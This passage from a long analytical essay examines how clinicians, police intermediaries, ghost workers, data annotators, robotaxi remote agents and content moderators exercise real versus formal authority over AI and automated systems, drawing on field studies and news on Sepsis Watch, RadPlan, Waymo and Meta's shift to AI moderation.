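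The change in habits is better supported than the loss of skill, because the researchers observed it directly. Nobody had timed the dosimetrists before RadPlan arrived, so the claim of "longer than they used to" relies on memory, and people who hear colleagues talk about losing skills may start to notice the same in themselves. The paper also has a few inconsistencies, such as quotations from two physicists whose numbers are missing from its list of participants. It supports Bainbridge's prediction but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

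Less experienced staff sometimes trusted RadPlan's proposals even in complex cases, while a senior physician ignored one for a patient with unusual anatomy. Some clinicians tried to keep in practice through habits of their own that the hospital did not require. One made at least one plan a week without the software. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Another clinician continued to outline tumors and organs by hand once a week, and recorded this as quality assurance for the AI.

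When clinicians worried that they were accepting plans without knowing why, the researchers added a display to RadPlan that showed them who had done what to earlier cases, when and for what reason. Managers could not see these logs. Some clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the software made them warier of their own quick approvals. Because the researchers were trying to fix the problem while they studied it, the study cannot show how a year of using RadPlan would affect clinicians without that help.

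The clinicians could use the logs as evidence against their managers. One physician said his team had caught 23 dose-limit breaches in a month that the AI had missed. When administrators questioned whether each shift needed two physicists, staff used the logs to argue that it did, and Ehsan and colleagues report that one team prevented a staff cut this way. Zuboff had hoped for something similar, but these workers benefited because the researchers had kept the records out of management's hands.

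If staff defend a job by counting the software's errors, the job becomes harder to defend as the software improves. If next year's version of RadPlan misses two dose limits a month instead of 23, the same logs would support having only one physicist per shift. One physicist wanted RadPlan to learn from the places where he kept overriding it, which would be good for patients but would lower the error count.

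### Radiologists and court staff who kept their discretion

RadPlan's users worried about agreeing with the software too readily, but professionals in some other workplaces hardly used theirs. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first opinion without giving a reason, which left the radiologists less certain.

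Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They did so by questioning the results and checking them against their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question the results this way and left them out of their decisions.

Radiologists in all three departments could see the scan and had the right to decide, so these two conditions cannot explain the difference. Those in the one department put effort into working out why they and the tool disagreed. Those in the other two kept complete control over their cases, but gained nothing from the AI and had no particular reason to find out where it went wrong. An administrator who counted disagreements between the tool and the final report might mistake them for vigilant overseers, when they had merely stopped considering the tool's results.

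Staff sometimes ignore software on purpose. Sociologist Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) compared newsrooms that used software to measure their online audience with criminal courts that used risk scores for defendants. In both settings, she found that the numbers' actual effect differed from the intended one. Journalists and legal professionals dragged their feet, gamed the numbers or criticized them openly. They kept their discretion partly because nobody forced them to use the scores. This discretion can protect people from inaccurate scores, but it also lets staff disregard accurate ones.

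### Police officers who began to replace the predictions

For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months studying how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers had to translate its output for police managers, which gave them far more influence than anyone had planned. They started as messengers who passed the predictions on, then became interpreters who explained them, and finally curators who selected what the managers would see. By the end they were replacing the algorithm's predictions with their own judgments.

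The officers could not see how the model worked either. The managers depended on them because the officers knew a little more than anyone else involved, as the proverb in the title suggests.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority explains the outcome well. The managers had the formal authority to decide where to send the police, but they were uninformed, so they followed whoever informed them. Real authority therefore passed to the intermediaries between the algorithm and the managers, rather than to the algorithm itself.

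### What gave intermediaries influence

The three health studies with the most detail on who controlled what show how differently organizations can distribute authority:

| | One patient's care | The rule behind many cases | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | The physician decided. The nurse influenced when and how the physician heard. | Developers, clinical experts and a committee decided, with feedback from nurses. | Clinical leaders discussed it, and an outside board monitored safety. |
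| Apotti | The physician decided. | A regional company made changes within the limits of Epic's software. | The physicians had no say. |
| RadPlan | The clinical team decided. | Clinicians used a vendor's product and wanted it to learn from their overrides. | An administrator asked for a right of veto without retaliation. |

Professional status matters most in the first column. Physicians made the final decision in all three systems, and a nurse who read a chart as well as any physician still had to persuade one. But the Finnish physicians' status did not get their tickets answered. Status also affects how much work it takes to have influence. The senior physician ignored RadPlan when he disagreed with it, while a Duke nurse who wanted a physician to act had to prepare a case, pick the right moment and ask how the physician's day was going.

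Access to independent evidence helped in every setting where people had it. The Duke nurses became more persuasive once they read the chart and could talk about the patient as well as the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, reading the chart made the nurses more likely to be informed themselves. The chart was not fully independent of the score, since the model used much of the same data, and a wrong lab result would have distorted both the score and the nurse's judgment. But nurses could still notice things in the chart that a single number could not convey.

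Staff need time to look at evidence before they can make much use of it. Duke chose the rapid response nurses partly because monitoring patients was already their job, while the emergency physicians had no time for another app. RadPlan saved its users time, and they argued about who should have it. When one clinician asked for time to practice planning by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another administrator said the board wanted productivity to rise by 20%. If a hospital uses all the saved time to treat more patients, its clinicians will have no extra time to question the software.

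The intermediaries who gained the most influence were those whom others had to rely on. Emergency physicians at Duke did not have the app, and Dutch police managers could not make sense of the predictions alone. The Apotti physicians did a great deal of repair work that was indispensable to daily operations, but the regional company that set the rules could make its next decision without them, so the quality of their repairs gave them no leverage over it.

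An organization can also easily take away a worker's place in the chain. Duke's team created the nurses' position when it decided who would get the iPads, and it could have given the physicians their own app. Evidence and skill last longer than a position. The nurses, for example, became good at assessing patients from digital records alone, and they could take that ability to another job even if the hospital reorganized the alerts.

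These comparisons cover only a few workplaces that differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much each condition contributes. A better test would change one condition at a time within a single organization, for example by giving half of a hospital's nurses protected time to read charts before they call.

### Influence that depends on other people's ignorance

The Dutch officers had authority over what their managers believed, but it is less clear that this authority was accountable. Accountable authority requires that someone else can ask for the reasons behind a decision, check the answer, and reverse the decision if the reasons are bad. Managers who could not understand the predictions had little chance of telling when an officer's correction was an improvement.

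The officers may well have been right. They presumably knew things about local crime that the model did not account for, and passing on a prediction they thought foolish would have been a kind of rubber-stamping. But once an officer replaces a prediction and the police act on the replacement, no one can find out what would have happened if they had followed the original. The model's developers also lose the chance to learn that it was wrong. The officers could have avoided some of this by showing the original prediction next to their own version, with a reason for the change.

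The Duke nurses' influence was weaker but easier to check. A physician who doubted a nurse's account could open the same chart, examine the patient and disagree, and the final decision was recorded under the physician's name. However, the physician had no way of knowing which alerts a nurse was holding back for a later call. The nurses probably had a good reason to wait, since an irritated physician might ignore the next warning, but they were deciding how urgent the alerts were, and nobody had formally given them that decision.

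A similar problem arises among the court staff Christin studied. A judge may be entitled to disregard a risk score, but if the court's official procedure includes the score and everyone quietly ignores it, a defendant cannot tell what the decision was based on, and officials evaluating the tool will credit or blame it for decisions it did not affect. Open criticism, which Christin also observed, avoids this problem because managers can respond to it.

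One test of an intermediary's influence is whether it would last if everyone else understood the system equally well. The police officers would probably lose much of their influence, since their managers could read the predictions themselves. The radiologists who questioned their tool would keep theirs, because it came from knowing how to read a scan. The Duke nurses fall in between. They would no longer need to defend an unexplained score, but someone would still have to notice the alert, read the chart and follow up on treatment. Influence that depends on others' ignorance gives its holder a reason to keep them uninformed, which is bad in an oversight role.

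Making people accountable for their influence has drawbacks for them. RadPlan's logs let clinicians examine each other's reasons, but the clinicians accepted the logs partly because managers could not see them. If managers gained access, they could check who overrode the software and why, and could also work out who was slow. The clinicians might then record fewer overrides, or stop overriding the software.

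### From scores to actions

Researchers can study only the workplaces that let them in. Ehsan and colleagues spent months giving clinicians unpaid advice on AI projects before the clinicians trusted them, and Duke's developers invited Elish themselves. An organization that has installed a bad tool and doesn't want to hear about it is unlikely to give researchers such access. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent organizations willing to listen to their staff. The Apotti study is an exception, because Ruckenstein recruited physicians through a medical society rather than their employer.

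The larger difficulty is that most of these tools only predict or recommend. Sepsis Watch produced a score, the police algorithm a forecast and RadPlan a draft plan, but nothing happened until a person acted. This gave intermediaries much of their influence, because a physician could not act on a warning that the nurse had not yet passed on, and police managers could not act on a prediction that an officer had removed.

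When an AI agent acts unless someone objects, the refund clerk gains no such influence by waiting, because the payment goes out in the meantime. She also loses the chance to present the case in her own way, because there is no colleague to persuade. The nurses' skill at timing and diplomacy would help her only when she needs another person to act, such as an engineer to correct the product codes.

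The nurses' habit of checking the evidence themselves should carry over better, but an agent may handle thousands of claims in the time the clerk takes to read one. The Duke nurses could open a chart before every call because the app gave them a manageable number of patients. None of these ethnographers observed what happens to this habit when cases arrive faster than anyone can read them.

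## Studies of ghost work and hidden human backup

The nurses at Duke could phone the physicians who acted on their warnings, but many people who fill the gaps in software never learn who uses their answers, and the users don't know that a person was involved. Gray, Suri and their team spent five years, starting in 2013, studying this ghost work in the United States and India. They conducted more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of experiments.

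The two researchers studied four platforms. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace for small paid tasks, and the Universal Human Relevance System is Microsoft's internal equivalent. LeadGenius is a startup that finds sales leads, and Amara is a nonprofit site where people caption and translate videos. Both researchers worked for Microsoft, according to a review of their book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. This may have helped them study Microsoft's platform, which outsiders rarely see, but it also gave their employer a stake in their findings.

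### A driver's photo that software could not match

The book follows one task from start to finish. Gray and Suri reconstructed it after spending time with workers who do such tasks, and they acknowledge that they never watched this one.

An Uber driver, here called Sam, shaves off his beard. Uber verifies drivers by comparing a new selfie with the photo on file. Its software cannot match Sam's photos, so it suspends his account without his knowledge. Uber then sends both photos through CrowdFlower, a platform that gives companies quick access to a crowd of workers. Ayesha accepts the task at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. She sees two thumbnail-size photos and a countdown, recognizes the same eyes and dimples, and clicks "okay". Sam's account works again just as he reaches his passenger.

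Ayesha earns nothing if the timer runs out before she answers. If she answers in time, Uber pays someone else to review her work. She gets paid within minutes if her answer meets a preset standard. Otherwise she goes unpaid and has no meaningful way to complain. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or 13,000 a day, depend on exchanges like this one.

Ayesha has more authority over this case than the Duke nurses had over a patient's treatment, because she decides with a click whether Sam can work that morning. But Uber decided that a mismatch suspends a driver and supplies the only evidence she sees. She cannot ask Sam for a second photo. If she notices that the software fails whenever a driver shaves, she has nobody to tell. Uber and the platform also control whether she gets paid and whether she sees another task.

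Some clients pay several workers to answer the same question and accept the majority answer. Each worker then has only one vote. If one worker notices a detail that four others miss, the client gets the wrong answer and may count hers as the mistake.

At a talk reported by Harvard Law School, Gray argued that ghost workers make important decisions under pressure and draw on their own experience to make them. Kala, who screens text for Microsoft from her bedroom in Bangalore, asks her teenage sons about slang she doesn't know. The client benefits from their help but sees only her yes-or-no answer.

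### Annotators who work from fixed categories

Ayesha's two possible answers came from the client. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined how clients who pay people to label a model's training data fix the possible answers in advance. They collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Most of the workers used three platforms in Venezuela or worked for an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires, called Alamo in the study.

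In one task, workers had to sort faces by race. The choices were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, and Indian, plus "Ambiguous" for faces whose race they could not identify. This American scheme made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Most labeling software did not let workers add labels to the menu. A worker who thought the categories were wrong still had to pick one, and the dataset recorded her choice as if she agreed with them.

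The client also defined what counted as an error. Gonzalo, who labeled hate speech, said the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark him wrong if he labeled it that way. A machine learning engineer in Germany told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Under that definition, an accuracy score measures agreement with the client, so it cannot show when the worker is right and the client is wrong.

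Clients have good reason to want consistent labels, because a driving system would learn little from a thousand people who each defined "pedestrian" differently. But someone must be able to correct a bad definition. One client's instructions for labeling street scenes at first covered people sitting on the ground or on benches but not people lying there. The client later added a label for them. Platform workers generally could not send feedback to clients, so such corrections depended on the client noticing the gap.

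Workers also had strong financial reasons not to object. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. One worker with diabetes bought her insulin with her earnings and said she could not risk losing the job, so even a formal right to dispute instructions would have been hard for her to use.

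In one project at Alamo, the client let the workers invent the labels for vehicles in road footage. The client wanted "neutral" Spanish without Argentine idioms, so the workers and their managers often debated which words it would consider neutral. They had gained some influence over the labeling and used it to guess what the client would like.

### Data workers in the United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes much the same conditions in the United States as in Venezuela. Poverty and distance therefore may not fully explain why Venezuelan workers have so little say. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Many of these workers rate search results or AI answers for contractors that serve large technology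 companies.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. Only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to remain in good standing. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. Most respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

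A rater at the contractor Telus described being paid for five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, though the video might last three hours. At normal speed, five minutes is enough to watch less than 3% of a video that long, but the final record still shows that a person reviewed it.

Raters can also lose the option of saying they don't know. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to pass along specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. When a rater passes along a question about heart drugs, the client at least learns that the question needs a specialist. Under the new policy, the client may get a rating that doesn't show the rater lacked expertise.

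Workers who disagreed with a decision about their work had few ways to contest it. One former worker for the platform Outlier was suspended for three months and received only what looked like a template reply from the support team. The suspension ended when a manager the worker had happened to message intervened.

The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Some figures are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one passage and 19% in another. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people better than they describe the industry. The accounts of vague standards, bans and unpaid work are more convincing, because Miceli and Posada heard similar ones from workers on another continent.

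Tahlia Kirk, one of the workers interviewed, was a technical writer for Accenture on Google projects, where writers followed about 400 style guidelines. The writers thought their jobs were safe because their AI tool did not check for all of the guidelines. Kirk said, however, that the number was shrinking to around 200. Gray and Suri expected people to keep their tasks until software could match them, but a client that controls the standard can also lower it until the software can meet it.

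### Professionals who train models in their own occupations

AI companies increasingly want examples from people with professional training. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports on startups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. That average doesn't account for how many hours they work. One Mercor contractor in the union's survey was training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would.

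A professional who writes a model answer can have more influence than Ayesha, who settled one driver's case, because the answer may affect how the system handles thousands of later questions. But once the writer submits the answer, the client decides whether to use it. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier told the union's researchers that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down one of their answers. Managers advised people in that position to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing.

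A professional degree doesn't guarantee work that requires it, either. One worker with a doctorate said the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else.

In the survey, 36% of the workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% thought they were training it to replace other people's. These beliefs don't establish that the jobs will be replaced, and the growth of companies like Mercor fits Gray and Suri's expectation that new tasks keep appearing. But people may not keep the newer tasks for long. One AI trainer in Texas had rated AI systems on tasks that involved rating AI.

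### Robotaxi staff who advise the car

Gray and Suri studied workers who answer questions about photos and text. At robotaxi companies, remote staff answer questions about a moving vehicle with passengers inside, and critics have asked whether these staff are secretly driving the vehicle.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote agents advise its cars but do not control them. When a car's software cannot decide how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote agent, who can look through the cameras and suggest a lane or a path. The software can use or reject the suggestion. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave the same account around a Senate hearing in February 2026. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* quotes him as saying that the vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task".

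Remote staff in the robotaxi industry mostly advise, but Tesla's can also take control. They can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on responses from seven companies. In a letter described in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo said that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though they had done so only in training.

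Waymo's remote agents have no formal authority to command a car, but their advice can in effect decide what it does. The software requests help because it is unsure, so it may have little basis for rejecting a confident reply. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

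One incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. Markey blames the industry's lack of standards and notes that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. It is unclear whether the agent in the school bus case had an American license. Markey also criticizes the slower connection to agents abroad, which takes 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for those in the United States. This seems less important, since an extra tenth of a second matters little to a car that has already stopped to wait. The research he cites concerns driving a car remotely, and his office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay makes advice dangerous.

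Remote agents also cannot do much of what an overseer does. Waymo says they respond only to requests and do not continuously monitor the cars. If the software assigns high confidence to a bad decision, it sends no request, so no agent reviews it. In Baum and Laux's terms, an agent is in the loop when a car cannot proceed without an answer, but neither in the loop nor on it for the rest of the trip.

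Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, which works out to roughly one hour of agent time for every 340 miles. This figure includes time that agents spend waiting, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. But if Waymo published the figure every year, outsiders could begin to check whether human work persists as the software improves. New cities may keep adding to that work. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for as the service spread to 15 American cities.

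The agents have no authority to halt the fleet either. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway operations in November 2026 after a ban in California. An agent who thought the cars were unsafe on freeways could only answer the next question from a car, while a regulator that never sees those questions could take the whole fleet off a type of road.

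### Workers who gained some control

Many ghost workers value the work because it gives them control over their lives. On the four platforms that Gray and Suri studied, between 29% and 54% of workers gave something other than money as their main reason for working, such as learning skills or being their own boss. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, came to earn more than anyone else in her town. Lakshya, an engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed in an accident, turned to online work after employers had rejected him for a year. Clients on his platform see only an identification number, so they cannot turn him away for his disability, but the same anonymity makes it hard for a worker like Ayesha to be heard.

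Venezuelan annotators also help each other by writing Spanish guides for colleagues who struggle with English instructions and by warning them about buggy tasks that mark correct answers as wrong. This protects their pay, but it also helps them give clients the answers the clients already wanted. A worker who skips a faulty task avoids a penalty, but the task stays available to anyone who hasn't heard the warning.

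Unions and informal groups have won more lasting improvements. Alamo's annotators became permanent staff after they organized. In the United States, raters who evaluate Google's search results won their first raise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture negotiated a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks of severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes. These terms make it less risky for workers to object to an instruction, but don't give them the right to change it.

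Some companies have also chosen to treat such workers better. Gray and Suri present LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that a platform's design can improve the work. LeadGenius hired Danelle, one of its ghost workers, as office manager, and Amara made a translator named Virginia a project manager. Both moved into visible jobs with colleagues who knew them. Waymo also made its remote agents more visible by publishing how many it had on duty, although a senator was already asking by then.

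### The workers and clients whom researchers miss

Researchers have no complete list of ghost workers to sample from, and even with one they would have to choose between sampling workers and sampling tasks. Gray and Suri found that most people who join a platform soon leave, while roughly 20% of the workers do 80% of the work. If 100 people complete 1,000 tasks in that proportion, twenty of them do an average of 40 tasks each and the other eighty do an average of 2.5. A researcher who picks a worker at random will probably meet someone who is just trying the platform out, while one who picks a task at random and interviews whoever did it will probably meet someone who depends on the income. The two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about how much freedom the work offers.

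Recruitment adds to the problem. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan participants through worker groups on Facebook and Discord, so all of these participants had colleagues to ask for help. Workers without such contacts may be worse off, but the study did not include them. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) notes that even large international surveys had reached relatively few people in the region, most of them Venezuelans.

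Researchers know still less about the clients. Miceli and Posada interviewed eight clients and attended some of Alamo's client meetings, but only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. When Gray asked people who hired ghost workers what they knew about the workers, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?" *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) is one of the few studies to focus on what clients do.

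This gap matters because only the client knows whether it acted on Ayesha's click at once, averaged it with four others or threw it away. Interviews with workers can show that they had no formal say over the rule, but measuring their real authority over cases would require the client's records. The robotaxi companies presumably have such records, since every request and reply passes through their systems.

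## Content moderators before and after the move to AI review

Content moderators also do ghost work, but outsiders can follow more of it because social media companies publish their rules and some enforcement figures. Recent layoffs also help test whether such jobs last. In 2025 and 2026, Meta, TikTok and their contractors cut thousands of jobs, many of them in moderation, while the platforms gave more of the reviewing to AI systems.

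### One flagged post from detection to appeal

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her empty biscuit tin with the caption "I'm going to kill my brother", and the platform's software scores the post as a possible threat of violence. Algorithms sort posts, handle some automatically and pass the unclear or sensitive ones to people, according to *Inside content moderation*, a 2025 overview by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society.

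The biscuit tin is an unclear case, so it goes into a queue for a moderator, who probably works for a contractor in a country with lower wages. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarizes Sarah Roberts's research on such moderators, who review hundreds of items a day, have seconds to decide on each, and must memorize complex policies that often change.

The moderator has to apply the written policy to the post. If the policy forbids any stated intention to kill an identifiable person, the post breaks it, but if there is an exception for obvious jokes, the post is probably allowed because of the biscuit tin. She leaves the post up and opens the next one. An auditor may later review the post and mark her decision right or wrong. If she had removed it, its author could have appealed, and the platform would have reviewed it again.

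The moderator has no say over detection, which also determines what she doesn't see. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta used large language models in 2025 to take posts out of the review queue when the models had high confidence that the posts broke no rule. This saves reviewers time, but they never see a post that the models wrongly clear. Similarly, Waymo's remote agents never hear about a bad decision that the car makes with high confidence.

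The moderator also has no say over the policy. Stenzel and colleagues point out that the guidelines come largely from richer countries, while much of the reviewing happens in places such as Kenya and the Philippines. A hand sign that means "OK" in the United States is offensive in Brazil. A Brazilian moderator knows this but can act on it only where the policy allows it.

Moderators have the most discretion in the few seconds when they decide on a post. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* and found four processes behind these decisions: spotting patterns, personal perception, knowledge shared with colleagues, and finding efficient ways to work. The moderators had several policies to apply and little time, so they judged posts without their context and aimed for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. Two moderators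 could therefore treat the same post differently, and each could defend her decision.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, found what they call "bounded discretion" among moderators at leading Chinese platforms. These moderators balance the sometimes conflicting demands of several parties, partly through unspoken understandings, and their inconsistencies become part of how the platform governs. Zhao and Zhang's *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance* (2026), based on fieldwork inside three Chinese "super platforms," describes a similar balancing act when moderators decide with the help of algorithms. One moderator at a large Chinese company, who uses the pseudonym Chen Lijia, was blunter, saying "We're just tools" in an interview that the China Media Project translated.

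Both descriptions could be accurate. When instructions are vague or conflicting, a moderator has real influence over a single post because she has to decide what the instructions leave open. That discretion doesn't extend to the instructions, and the company can end it by writing a clearer rule.

### When accuracy means agreeing with the auditor

Companies use quality audits to limit this discretion. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) cites earlier findings that front-line moderators work under quotas and accuracy requirements. If the auditor's reading of the policy determines which answers are correct, a moderator's accuracy score measures agreement with the auditor, just as an annotator's score measures agreement with the client.

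To protect her score, a moderator should remove a post whenever she thinks the auditor would more likely than not remove it, even if she disagrees. She may be certain that the biscuit tin post is a joke, but if auditors have lately been strict about the word "kill", she might estimate a 70% chance that the auditor would remove it. If the auditor checks her decision, she then has a 70% risk of an error mark for leaving the post up and a 30% risk for removing it. Her own judgment of the post helps her score only if it helps her predict the auditor's decision.

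Scoring moderators by how often they agree with an auditor can rank them in the wrong order. If the auditor misjudges 4 posts in a sample of 100, a moderator who judges all 100 correctly scores 96% and misses a 98% target, while one who has learned to match the auditor's decisions, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

The same thing happens when the rule is at fault. Facebook removed Nick Ut's famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam after a user named Egeland posted it. According to Tarleton Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet*, a paid reviewer almost certainly made that decision. The removal followed Facebook's policy on this specific image, which trainers had used as an example of a post to remove. A moderator who left it up because of its historical importance would have been wrong by the company's standards.

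Companies have good reasons to audit moderators' decisions. Users can fairly expect the same treatment for the same joke, and audits can catch moderators who approve everything without looking. A company could keep these benefits and still learn about bad rules by letting moderators record their disagreement with a policy while applying it. Someone with the power to change the policy would then have to read their objections. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people who work in trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users. Most had been managers or directors, and even at that level the researchers found "responsibility with limited autonomy".

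The audit also makes the job easier to automate. It produces a growing collection of posts with approved verdicts, and machine learning is good at predicting verdicts from past examples. A moderator who has learned to predict the auditor's decisions is doing the part of the job that software can most easily learn.

### Volunteers who help write the rules

Reddit relies mostly on unpaid volunteers to moderate its topic forums, called subreddits. These volunteers help write their community's rules as well as enforce them, so when two of them disagree about a comment, they may also be disagreeing about what the rule should be.

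*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same item.

At most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were in dispute, rather than the reported one case in seven. The reported figure, 13.54%, is a share of actions, and every disputed case involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can therefore cover at most about 289,000 comments.

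In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, and in 93% of those the bot had removed something that a person then restored. For example, a simple word filter might remove the biscuit-tin joke because it contains the word "kill", and a volunteer would put it back. The study also reports that bots took part in only 46% of disputed cases, which fits the other figures if 46% is actually the bots' share of the actions.

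Moderators who reversed another person's decision had been moderators for 51 days longer, on average, than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could also reflect status, since newcomers may hesitate to overrule a veteran. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it treats whichever action came last as the correct one.

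The researchers then asked language models to judge 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The models matched the final decision less often on the disputed cases. Disputes often concerned trolling and other behavior where a user's intent is hard to read from the text. Newer models may read intent better. But when experienced moderators disagree about what their community should allow, the comment alone isn't enough to predict which of them will make the final decision.

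The proportion of disputes may be unusually high in this sample, because the subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mainly political or controversial. The logs also stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They show how people corrected simpler bots, and are weak evidence of how often people would need to correct a current system.

Asking volunteers to vote doesn't necessarily give them this kind of influence. Zhao and Hu (2025) studied volunteer jurors on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that the platform used their votes, which were usually one-sided, to endorse its own final decisions. The jurors' written reasons suggested that their motivation was fading. Reddit's volunteers, by contrast, can restore a comment in their own subreddit and change the filter that removed it.

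### Meta's move to AI review

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began relying less on automation in January 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that automatically scanning for every violation had caused "too many mistakes". Meta focused its automated scans on illegal and severe content and relied more on users' reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half after these changes, which suggests that a platform can make fewer mistakes by judging fewer posts.

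On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and depend less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators. Meta (2026) promised to switch only where the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods. In early tests, the new systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

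Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts would still write the policies, train and test the AI systems, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a June Financial Times article, reporting that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Informants told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denied. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* draws on the same article but dates the takeover of half the requests to 2025, while heise describes it as the situation in June 2026.

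Some coverage confused the share of review tasks with the share of staff. Hutchinson (2026) reports that AI would take over 90% of review tasks, but the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to 90% of staff. If nine out of ten review requests take 10 seconds each and the tenth takes five minutes, software that handles the nine short ones saves 90 seconds out of 390, or less than a quarter of the reviewers' time. The number of jobs lost depends on how long the remaining cases take, which none of these reports gives.

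Meta staff described the results of the move to AI review in The Guardian on November 25, and *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their complaints. They said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. They also said users then had more trouble getting those mistakes fixed. One insider had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

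Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. It also said people could appeal. It had given the Financial Times the same two figures in June.

The 13% is a relative reduction, meaning the AI systems make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human reviewers make. Neither news summary includes the human error rate or identifies who decided what counted as a mistake. The nearest public baseline is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), where the company first published global figures on enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and more than 36.5 million wrongful actions on Facebook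 that quarter.

Those figures combine the work of software and people, so they don't give the reviewers' error rate either. If reviewers did get 10 of every 100 removals wrong, a 13% improvement would leave nearly 9 wrong.

Meta also says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system. If the 13% comes from such a comparison, the AI systems agree with senior reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. Quality audits also measure this agreement, so the figure is believable, but it would not reveal any mistakes the senior reviewers share.

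### TikTok's cuts and the workers' challenges

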